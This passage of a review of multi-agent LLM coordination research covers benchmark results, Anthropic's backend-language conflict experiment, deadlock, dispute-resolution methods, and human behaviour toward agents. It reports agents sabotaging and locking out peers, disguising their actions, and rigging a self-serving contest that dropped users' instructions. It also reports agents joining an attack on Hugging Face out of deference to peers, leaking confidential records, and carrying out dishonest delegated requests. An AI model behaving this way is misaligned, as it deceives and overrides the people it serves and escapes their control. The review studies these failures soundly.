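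In the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes of testing but the single machine has only 105, so the best plan drops one change. The table shows the share of the possible value that each arrangement merged in this scenario.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65% | 55% |
| With a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| With a stated order of priority | 97% | 67% |
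| With the order, and the last change told to stand down | 83% | 95% |
| With a lead and the order | 45% | 67% |
| With a lead, the order, and the last change cut at once | 95% | 96% |

A stated order was enough for Opus 5 agents, but Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction that the owner of the last change should give up, perhaps because a ranking doesn't specify that this owner should stop using the machine. The four arrangements with a stated order had only four or five runs each, so differences such as 97% against 83% may be noise. The teams with a stated order also had an advantage over the coordinator, which never received the release manager's order.

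At the clinic, the agents got more forceful instructions. Before offering an urgent patient anything other than a same-day visit, an agent had to reread the chart and look for a routine appointment to move. It also had to act on what other callers told it about patients, and to book the patient before doing anything else. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Their coordinators, which again didn't get the new instructions, scored 84.3% and 74.2%.

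For the group orders, one fix was to have the platform refuse to place an order until the agent had read all its messages. This was tested on runs that had failed. Because results vary by chance, 45.5% of Opus 5's failed runs and 30.3% of Sonnet 5's succeeded when repeated without any change. With the check, 73.1% and 62.3% succeeded. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference, with 47.4% and 29.4% succeeding.

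Written house rules against ordering early and changing other people's items worked less reliably. They raised the rate of honored requests from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. But more than 90% of harmful changes to another person's items still came before any message from that person's agent. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between rules that agents can read and rules that software enforces. It tested new teams of coding agents with and without the working rules that earlier teams had developed. Their software scored 25.4% for correct behavior without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the system also enforced them.

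No single remedy worked everywhere because the teams failed for different reasons. The teams sharing a token budget needed someone to make a decision, and a lead did that. A lead couldn't have ensured that Darius got his dinner, because the agent placing the order still might not have read his request. Reading every message wouldn't have helped many of Opus 5's clinic patients, whose agents had the facts but wouldn't move a routine appointment. Telling agents to move other people's bookings more freely would probably do harm in the group orders, where agents already changed other people's items too readily. Some remedies also need someone with authority over all the users. An employer can appoint a lead, but agents working for people who don't know each other may have nobody to appoint one.

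### Partners whose tasks don't compete

Agents also do badly together when their tasks are fully compatible. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. Each agent adds one feature to its own copy of the same program and can message its partner. The researchers then merge the two copies and test both features. They had already written a version of each program with all the features, which showed that both agents could succeed. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

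The paper's abstract gives an average drop in success of 30%, but its detailed counts show a larger drop. Across five models, single agents succeeded in 1,039 of 3,260 attempts and pairs succeeded in 558, 46% fewer. After adjusting for task difficulty, Khatua and colleagues estimated the drop at 41%.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced clashes between their edits but didn't make the pairs succeed more often. In one case, two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words about which lines each would edit. They never settled whether a new option should be on or off by default, and one of them reported the wrong setting. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to agents ignoring what their partner had said it was doing, 32% to broken promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as leaving a question unanswered.

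Teams with more agents did worse. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. The decline was much smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of joint planning in simulated physical tasks, where average success fell from 48.8% to 43.1% with the same increase in agents. The strongest models' results there stayed fairly stable, so adding agents doesn't always lower success much.

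Newer results depend heavily on the tools the agents share. Du and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the coding tasks. A single agent completed 26, an ordinary pair 13, and a pair under enforced rules 28. A May 2026 update from CooperBench (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 56% of tasks alone and 51% in pairs that shared their code through Git, the standard system for tracking changes to software. Sharing code caused a new problem. In 32% of pairs, both agents submitted identical code, often with one feature missing.

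A pair with a lead, a shared task list and a shared notepad did better than a single agent, at 61%. In a smaller comparison, removing the notepad cut successes from 31 of 50 tasks to 15 of 46. The lead had to combine both agents' work by itself, which took about two extra minutes per task and created a single point of failure. When these teams failed, the combined code usually didn't run.

### How much of the loss is rivalry?

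The coding results show how much agents can lose when they aren't competing for anything. The table compares those losses with Opus 5's losses in the four environments. The last column gives the share of the single agent's result that is lost when separate agents do the work.

| Task and source | Do users' goals compete? | Single agent | Separate agents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, Paliskara and colleagues | Yes | 64% | 30% | 53% |
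| Group orders, Paliskara and colleagues | Yes | 88% | 44% | 50% |
| Clinic, Paliskara and colleagues | Yes | 84.3% | 70.5% | 16% |
| Merge queue, Paliskara and colleagues | Yes | 92% | 81% | 12% |
| Coding with Claude Opus 4.6, Du and colleagues | No | 55% | 28% | 50% |
| Coding with GPT-5, Khatua and colleagues | No | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Coding with GPT-5.5 and shared Git, CooperBench | No | 55.5% | 51.0% | 8% |

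The two ranges overlap almost completely, so poor coordination alone could produce losses as large as nearly all of those in the competitive tasks. But the tasks and models differ too much to isolate the effect of rivalry by subtracting one loss from another. On the token budget, this method would attribute 3 percentage points of the loss to rivalry if the Opus 4.6 result is used as the comparison, and 45 if the GPT-5.5 result is used.

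The remedies are more informative because each changes one thing within the same environment. The clinic instructions and the message check recovered much or all of the loss, even though each agent still served its own user. If rivalry had been the main cause, reading a rival's messages should have made little difference.

One version of the merge queue comes close to testing directly whether loyalty to individual users caused the gap between team and coordinator. A written charter told the four agents to treat their changes as a single release, in which only the total value counts. If loyalty caused the gap, the charter should have closed most of it. Averaged over the three scenarios, it closed about a quarter of the gap for Opus 5 and an eighth for Sonnet 5. These fractions are rough. The charter also told agents to agree on an order early, which helps coordination as well. On the other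 hand, the ordinary notes already asked every agent to help land the most valuable set of changes, so there was less rivalry to remove.

Rivalry therefore probably explains less than half of the loss at the clinic, in the group orders and in the merge queue. The token budget is harder to judge. The best remedy there was a lead agent whose decisions the others had instructions to accept, which would help whether the agents were fighting over tokens or just needed someone to decide. Still, most agents in the larger teams never touched a job, which is some evidence against rivalry, because an agent competing for its own user would probably not sit idle while the budget ran out.

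## How do conflicts between agents with incompatible instructions end?

Agents with incompatible instructions may agree on a solution, give up, run out of time, or fight until one locks the others out. In Anthropic's experiment on such conflicts, copies of its newest model nearly always reached an agreement, though sometimes only after one had locked the others out. But an agreement between agents can still fail their users, as in some runs where two of the three agents agreed to abandon what their users had asked for.

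### Three languages for one program

In the language experiment mentioned above, the shared program was a backend, the part of a service that runs on a server, originally written in Python. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model their own virtual computers and shared control of a fourth, which ran the backend. One copy had instructions to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. None of them knew about the others at first. The researchers ran 120 groups per model and observed each group for four hours.

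Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged the others' work, disguised what they were doing and protected their own changes. In many runs, one agent locked the others out. Some agents saw the risk in this. One agent, using Mythos Preview, noted that a lockout could harm real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless fight that would make the program unusable.

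Anthropic sorted the endings into four types.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access |
| Passivity | All agents but one refused to take part any longer |
| Truce | All agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

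The 98% measures how the conflicts ended and gives little information about how the agents behaved before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the fight by force, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic counted these runs as truces. It concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner.

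The figures also don't show how often these conflicts happen outside tests. Anthropic says something it saw in real use inspired the experiment, but doesn't describe the case. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers assigned the clashing tasks on purpose and gave the agents enough control to lock one another out. Ordinary systems seldom combine clashing tasks with that much control.

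### What came before a truce

The agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they then apologized in the program's records, removed the harmful code they had planted, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had not.

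Once an agent recognizes that the other side is following its own instructions, it no longer has a reason to treat that side as an attacker. If it also undoes the damage it caused, the other side has no reason to retaliate. But the instructions are still incompatible, and only a person with authority over the program can fix that, by changing what at least two of the agents are supposed to do.

Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. This fits the results, but newer models differ from older ones in many ways. A simple test would be to tell the older models at the start that two other agents have different instructions. If they fought because they didn't recognize this, they should fight much less.

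### Contests that the agents arranged

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict without a person by agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent's private reasoning shows that it liked this idea because it expected Rust to win. It called the proposal self-serving but principled, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program and their users' instructions.

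An objective measure can still favor one side. Suppose the Rust version runs fastest, the Go version takes the least time to finish, and most of the company's programmers know TypeScript. Each agent can honestly propose a measure by which its own language wins, and whichever agent gets the others to accept its measure has practically won.

*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that although the truce succeeded, the delegation failed because the agents' deal dropped two users' requests. This is partly unfair to the agents, because the backend could end up in only one language, so any outcome, even a wise manager's decision, would have disappointed at least two users. A contest satisfies at least as many users as a lockout, and it probably does less damage and produces a better program.

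The losing users had no say in the outcome. One of them may have wanted Go for a good reason unrelated to speed, such as compatibility with another system. A better standard for success is therefore whether the users learned of the conflict while they could still decide it. Agents meet that standard when they stop and ask a person, but not when they hold a contest and treat the result as final. Anthropic counts both as truces, so the 98% doesn't show how often the users got to decide.

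An agent's willingness to give way can also cause harm. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses a group of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. At least one of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under other agents contributed to this deference. Anderson sees the balance as difficult because agents that readily drop their own task for the group's are easier to draw into collusion, while agents that cling to their task may start turf wars and be harder to correct.

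### Deadlock

Agents can also block one another when their instructions are compatible. In a deadlock, each agent holds something another agent needs while waiting for something another agent holds, so none can continue. Suppose three agents share a database (tool 1), a test machine (tool 2) and a release system (tool 3), and each agent needs two of these tools at the same time.

| Agent | Tools needed | Takes first, without a rule | Takes first, with a fixed order |
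|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 and 1 | 3 | 1 |

Without a rule, agent A holds tool 1 and waits for 2, B holds 2 and waits for 3, and C holds 3 and waits for 1. None of them lets go, so they wait forever. A rule that everyone must take the lower-numbered tool first prevents this, because C must then get tool 1 before taking tool 3. If A gets tool 1, C waits without taking tool 3. B, which already holds tool 2, can take tool 3, finish and return both. A can then take tool 2 and finish, and C goes last.

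The rule prevents deadlock for any number of agents and tools. In a deadlock, the agents wait in a circle, each for a tool that the next one holds. Under the rule, an agent only waits for a tool with a higher number than the ones it has. The numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still end up where they started, which is impossible. But the deadlock can return if even one agent ignores the order, as when C takes tool 3 first.

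*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers, a classic version of this problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Copies of one model play all five. At each step, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait.

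When all five philosophers acted at once and couldn't talk, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Philosophers that acted at random deadlocked in only 13%. Identical agents tend to reach for the same side at once, much as they did in the job queue. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash under different conditions.

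| Change | Runs with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Prompt to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two at random | 0% |
| Prompt that sets which fork to take first, alternating by seat | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

A single round of messages probably failed because the agents all announced their plans at once and could not respond to each other. With three rounds, they could revise their plans before acting. The alternating rule differs from a numbered order but works for a similar reason, because five philosophers can get stuck only if they all hold the fork on the same side. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs, so a rate of 0% in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%.

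DPBench also counts a run as a deadlock if the philosophers haven't finished their meals after 30 steps, so some of the runs counted as deadlocks only showed excessive caution. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs even when the philosophers acted one at a time, largely because they kept waiting.

Agents can avoid deadlock and still get nothing done. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested newer models in a version where the philosophers take turns in random order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral Small 24B deadlocked in only 17%, but its philosophers never ate. It still scored 0.83, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, because the scoring formula gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. A developer who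 counts truces without checking what the users received would likewise count some failures as successes.

A fixed order would not have resolved the conflict over the backend either. If the three agents had taken turns, each would have replaced the previous agent's version, and the last agent's version would have remained. Agents can share tools by taking turns, but somebody has to choose between incompatible instructions.

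### Ways to settle a dispute

The main methods differ in what they need and how they fail.

| Method | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Something to divide or trade, and time for offers | One side won't move, or an agent gives away what its user wanted |
| Voting | Agreement on the options and on who may vote | Ties, votes that go in circles, or a mistaken majority |
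| Arbiter | A neutral third party with the facts and the power to enforce its ruling | A bad ruling, or one that the agents can ignore |
| Ranked authority | Reliable information about who outranks whom on this question | False claims, equal ranks, or a senior person who is wrong |
| Referral to a person | Someone with authority who answers in time, and agents that stop and ask | Delay, too many requests, or an agent that never asks |

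Negotiation works best when there is a middle ground. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, gave two agents a say over the same diesel generators and batteries in a simulated power grid. One wanted to cut costs, which at the hour tested meant running the generators and draining the batteries. The other wanted to save fuel and charge the batteries for emergencies. In a sample run, the two agents negotiated directly and agreed after five rounds to leave the generators off and drain the batteries a little. In another run, a third agent proposed compromises, and agreement took nine rounds. (Game theorists use "mediator" for a different device, a third party that players allow to decide for them.)

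Poudel and colleagues also replaced the third agent with a formula that averages the two sides' proposals, giving more weight to a side that has moved toward the last compromise. An agent whose first proposal was 10 units from the compromise and whose latest is 5 units away gets a weight of 10/5, or 2. In the sample run for this method, the agents failed to agree within ten rounds because one wouldn't switch from charging the batteries to draining them, so the formula's last average took effect by default. Across all 20 trials, the average results of the three methods were very close, so the choice of method may affect the time needed more than the outcome. Proposals can be averaged here because a battery can charge at half speed, but a program that must be in one language leaves little room for compromise.

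If each agent in the backend dispute votes for its own language, the result is a three-way tie. Second choices may not break the tie. Suppose the Rust agent ranks Go second, the Go agent ranks TypeScript second and the TypeScript agent ranks Rust second. Two of the three then prefer Rust to Go, two prefer Go to TypeScript, and two prefer TypeScript to Rust. If they vote on two languages first and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the winner. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites Arrow's theorem, which states that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

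A majority can also be wrong or short-lived. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), three agents answered a math problem with 17, 17 and 13. The majority answer was wrong, and the agents could still change their minds after reading each other's reasoning. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on choices such as whom to hire. The facts that all four agents knew favored the worse option, while individual agents held the facts that favored the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

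Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, compared voting, consensus and a single judge, using Llama 3 models. Consensus did better on knowledge questions, while voting and the judge did better on logic questions. These questions had correct answers and the agents had no conflicting interests, so the results are weak evidence about disputes between users. Kaesberg also recounts a more relevant case from the 1990s, in which a citizens' group debating public housing switched from consensus to a two-thirds vote. Its members liked having more influence, but the vote failed because some of them stayed away for strategic reasons.

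An arbiter is most useful when there are facts to check. When Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in software, a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. Choosing between users' wishes is harder, because no test can reveal the right answer. An arbiter also needs real power. In Anthropic's experiment with agents that built games together, naming one agent chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to the agent having no control over budgets and no power to cancel work. The team leads described above did help with a token budget, but the other agents were instructed to accept their decisions.

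A system can also fall back on another method if the arbiter fails. *S5-SHB Agent* (2026) describes a smart home in which a safety agent's command always wins and a language model settles other conflicts. If the model can't, the system compares the agents' past records and priorities. As a last resort, the agent with the highest fixed priority wins, which guarantees a decision but not necessarily a good one.

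### Does ranked authority work?

Ranking people or agents by authority settles conflicts quickly. The best evidence on ranked authority comes from *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studies a single agent that serves several users. This is simpler than a dispute between agents but raises the same question of whose instructions count. In one example, a chief executive tells the agent to halt development of a new model, and an engineer tells it to continue. The agent knows each user's authority level and must choose which instructions to follow, then carry them out.

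Most of the strongest models in the set of 26 were good at choosing which instructions to follow. The selection score runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both following the wrong instructions and rejecting the right ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored 96.9. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1, largely because it accepted fewer than half of the instructions it should have followed.

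Models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The conflict may explain only part of this drop, because the requests in the conflict cases may also have been harder for some models. When Yang and colleagues removed the other users and kept only a top-ranked user's request, Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points, but GPT-5.2 didn't improve and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse.

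Spelling out the hierarchy doesn't reliably help either. The researchers gave four models a verified list of users and their authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B, fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not clearly change for the other two. Job titles can also mislead an agent. When an intern, rather than a more senior colleague, had the final say on a task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models were unaffected.

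People can also lie about their authority. In another test, an agent guarded confidential records, and in some versions users without access falsely claimed permission or pressured the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leaked something by the end of 36% of the conversations. GPT-5.2 never leaked anything, but it failed to serve legitimate users properly in 55% of them. These failures are a good reason to have software outside the model verify permissions.

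Yang and colleagues warn that the fixed hierarchy is part of their test, not a recommendation. They think authority should come from ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest an agent's decision. In the backend dispute, authority would then depend on who is responsible for the program, and that person may not be the most senior of the three users.

### When to ask a person

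Of these methods, only referring the conflict to a person lets the users change their instructions. Referral depends on an agent noticing the conflict and stopping, and models differ in how they handle this. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents software repairs that they could not complete without changing a protected test file. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each had a different way of deciding whether to persist, stop or ask for help.

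*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the system should enforce the conditions for stopping through rules that the agents can't rewrite. Repeated overwriting is an obvious trigger. For example, if two agents replace the same file three times within an hour, the software could freeze the file and notify its owner. Stopping shouldn't depend on the agents' own judgment, because some fought first and apologized only later.

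Agents can also ask too often. A person who is asked about every small clash will start approving requests without reading them, and a conflict at midnight may have to wait until morning. Waiting does less harm if agents can keep working without affecting one another. The three agents could each have finished a version on a separate copy of the backend, leaving the original alone until its owner chose one. The work on two of the versions would be wasted, but the owner could compare all three on whatever mattered to the company, including things none of the agents had thought to measure.

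## How do people behave when they compete with LLM agents or through them?

People who can chat with an LLM agent before a game cooperate with it about as much as with another person, but some experiments without a chat find that people treat a machine a little worse than a person. People who let an agent act for them ask for more cheating when they can hint at what they want rather than state it. In real use, most of the documented harm comes from volume, because AI lets a few people send a website or a group of volunteers far more work than before and leave others to bear the burden.

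### Do people exploit a cooperative machine?

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes an influential 2021 experiment by Karpus and colleagues, run before LLM agents were common. People expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Their expectation of cooperation suggests that those who defected were taking advantage of the AI rather than protecting themselves from being cheated. Psychologists call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty, and it is clearest in games that people play only once and without talking.

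*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cooperate less when they believe their opponent is a machine. Thirty people aged 18 to 29 each played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for cash in proportion to their total score. They were told they were playing 50 rounds against a person, 50 against a program that followed fixed rules and 50 against an LLM, in random order. The opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximize its own score. Participants cooperated in 54% of rounds when told the opponent was a person, 47.5% when told it was a rule-based program and 47.7% when told it was an LLM.

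The gap of about 6 percentage points is small, and it came mainly from the 15 men. They cooperated 58.4% of the time with the "person" and 42.4% with the "rule-based program", while the women cooperated with the "rule-based program" 52.7% of the time. With so few people, the difference between men and women could easily disappear in a larger sample. The setup may also have made the labelled opponents harder to tell apart. Participants sat in one glass room and could see an experimenter in another, who entered the model's moves and also posed as the human player. Still, when asked which of the two machines they had most wanted to outscore, 63.3% chose the LLM.

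Being told that a player is an AI seems to matter less when people can't respond to that player individually. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people played ten rounds of a public goods game with a scripted program. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The program was set to contribute always, only if others did, or never. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved and not on what they had been told about the fourth player. They saw only anonymous totals, so they couldn't tell what the program had given, or reward or punish it alone.

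### One conversation is enough

Anwar and Georgalos ran the most informative of these experiments in 2026, with 234 participants at two British universities. Most knew they were playing against an AI chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each person played seven games of the prisoner's dilemma. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. In each round, both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 points and the other got none. Participants were paid 8 pence per point for one randomly chosen game, and earned £14.89 on average, including £5 for turning up.

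Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without a chat, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

| Partner | Chat | Participants | University | First three games | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | Birmingham | 34% | 52% |
| AI | Before each game | 72 | Lancaster | 79% | 83% |
| AI | Before each round | 54 | Lancaster | 83% | 82% |
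| Person | Before each round | 54 | Birmingham | 65% | 70% |

Defecting against this AI usually earned people less than cooperating. The AI nearly always cooperated in the first round and then mostly copied the participant's previous move. Against such a partner, someone who defects throughout a five-round game gets 37 points and then 17 four times, or 105 in total, while someone who cooperates throughout gets 150. At 8 pence a point, that is £8.40 against £12. Yet Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of the people who couldn't chat followed a strategy of always defecting. Many of them probably misjudged the AI, since cooperation rose as they gained experience. In a game played only once, exploiting a cooperative machine does earn more, so the older finding may well hold there.

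The chat probably worked because people learned from it what to expect. The AI announced that it would cooperate and then did so, so there was little to repair in later conversations. Participants almost always kept their own promises to cooperate, but they carried out their threats to punish a defecting partner only about half the time.

People who could chat before every round also cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although the difference was no longer clear in the last three games. The larger gap in the table, 83% against 69% over all seven games, partly reflects the AI's own behavior, because a round counts only if both players cooperate and the AI rarely defected first. The most common strategy seemed to be tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) with a human partner and cooperating no matter what with the AI. But hardly anyone defected,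 so it is hard to know how most players would have responded to a defection.

The chat groups with an AI partner played at Lancaster, while the group without a chat and the group with human partners played at Birmingham, so each of the main comparisons is also a comparison between two universities. The difference between universities is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 35 percentage points, but it could explain one of 8 points. There was also no group in which two people played without a chat, so the experiment can't show whether the 49% is low because the partner was a machine or because nobody could talk.

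### Expecting too much of the machine

People may compete differently against an LLM because they expect it to be clever. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins £3. If everyone guessed 50, the target would be about 33, so a player who expects this picks 33. If everyone picks 33, the target falls to 22, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but 0 is a good choice only against players who reason the same way.

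The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 when they were told that their two opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. The share who picked 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 who picked 0 against the LLMs, six said the models would reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number so that everyone would share the prize.

The students overestimated the LLMs, since both models picked 50. Against two guesses of 50, any guess from 0 to 49 wins, so the mistake didn't reduce their chance of winning. The models were from 2023, and a current one would probably do better. Everyone played the LLMs after playing other people. When the researchers left out the session in which the matching game against people came first, the gap in average guesses shrank to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The result is more about beliefs than harm,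 because the researchers paid out the same £3 whatever anyone guessed.

Zou and colleagues' example of competition between people and agents is SOTOPIA, a test of social skill that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024. Two characters, each played by a person or an LLM, share a scene, and each has a private goal. For example, one may want to sell a used table for a high price and the other to buy it for a low one. A rater then scores each character on seven scales, including how fully it reached its goal, whether it kept its secrets, whether it broke social rules, and how the conversation affected the relationship. In the hardest scenes, people reached their goals more fully than GPT-4 did.

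These scores don't include a collective outcome. A seller who pushes the buyer into paying far more than the table is worth to the buyer scores highly for reaching the goal and may lose points for damaging the relationship, but no scale measures whether the two together are better off than without the sale. SOTOPIA also can't show how competitively people would choose to act, because a script sets the players' goals and none of their own money is at stake.

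### Cheating through an agent

A person can also compete through an agent without ever dealing with the rival. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people become less honest when a machine acts for them. In one task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money if a higher number was reported. They could have a machine report the result for them. Some had to tell the machine exactly what to report, others chose honest or biased examples for it to learn from, and others gave it a general goal that put either profit or honesty first.

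People asked for more cheating when they chose the examples or set a goal than when they had to give explicit orders. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the study, reports that this was true whether people chose to delegate or had to. A likely reason is that "put profit first" doesn't feel like a lie the way "report a six when it was a two" does. People could also hint in ordinary language. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), one participant told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

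Köbis and colleagues found that machines were much more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions, although people did not always ask machines for more cheating. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30 out of 100 people ask for a false report. If human helpers comply with a third of these requests and machines with nine-tenths, the result is 10 false reports from the humans and 27 from the machines, even though the people asking are equally dishonest. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not end it.

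The researchers supplied the money in the die-roll task, so no rival lost anything. The study is therefore strong evidence about honesty but only indirect evidence about selfishness toward other people. It does suggest a risk when agents compete for something like a doctor's appointment, because a user who would never write "exaggerate my symptoms" may happily write "get me in as early as you can" and leave the rest to the agent. A clinic could reduce this risk by asking each user to confirm specific facts, such as the day the pain began, before the agent submits the request, so that the user would have to state any lie personally.

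### Crawlers at Wikipedia

A Wikipedia article is a public good, but the servers that deliver it are a common-pool resource. AI companies collect training data with crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. Crawlers put the same kind of pressure on a shared service as LLM agents do, although most crawlers are not LLM agents.

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that demand had grown significantly since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. The bandwidth used to download such files grew by 50%, according to a foundation figure cited in EMARKETER's *Web crawlers are draining Wikipedia's resources and infrastructure capacity*. Bots accounted for about 35% of page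 views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, according to the foundation's post, as quoted in jsr6720's *Robots all the way down*. On average, a page view by a bot therefore caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a view by a person.

Slides by Wikimedia explain why its system can handle a huge crowd of readers, such as the one that looked up Pope Leo XIV when he was elected in May 2025, much more easily than a crawler that reads every page once. The foundation has two main data centers and five smaller ones that keep copies of pages close to readers. People mostly read the same popular pages, so a nearby copy usually serves them. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests have to go all the way to a main data center.

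The companies that run the crawlers get the data, while the Wikimedia Foundation pays for the servers. Its engineers also have to block crawlers before they slow the site for readers. This was the main safeguard in 2025, and it required constant attention. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that there is "no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia because its content is available as bulk downloads. Using these would be cheaper for everyone, but a company that doesn't pay for the load has little reason to build a separate process for one site when its crawler already works on all of them.

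### Bug reports at curl

Volunteer software projects are short of a different resource, their maintainers' attention. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written in unusual detail about how AI has changed the security reports that strangers send in.

From 2019 to January 2026, curl paid a reward for each genuine vulnerability reported. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, or about $1,100 each. The project was then getting about two reports a week. Roughly 20% were what Stenberg called AI slop, and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. At one genuine vulnerability per 20 reports, the team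 spent 30 to 240 hours for each one it found this way.

The same figures show why people kept sending reports. A 5% chance of $1,100 is worth $55 on average. If an AI can write a report in a few minutes, sending it is worthwhile for the reporter even when it creates a day's work for the maintainers. A report of an invented flaw had a lower chance of earning the money, but it took the sender almost no effort.

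Curl first tried to change how reporters behaved. According to the Linux news site LWN, a form asking whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg also considered charging a fee, refunded for good reports, but thought it too hostile for an open project. Neither curl nor HackerOne, the platform that received its reports, had a way to collect the fee.

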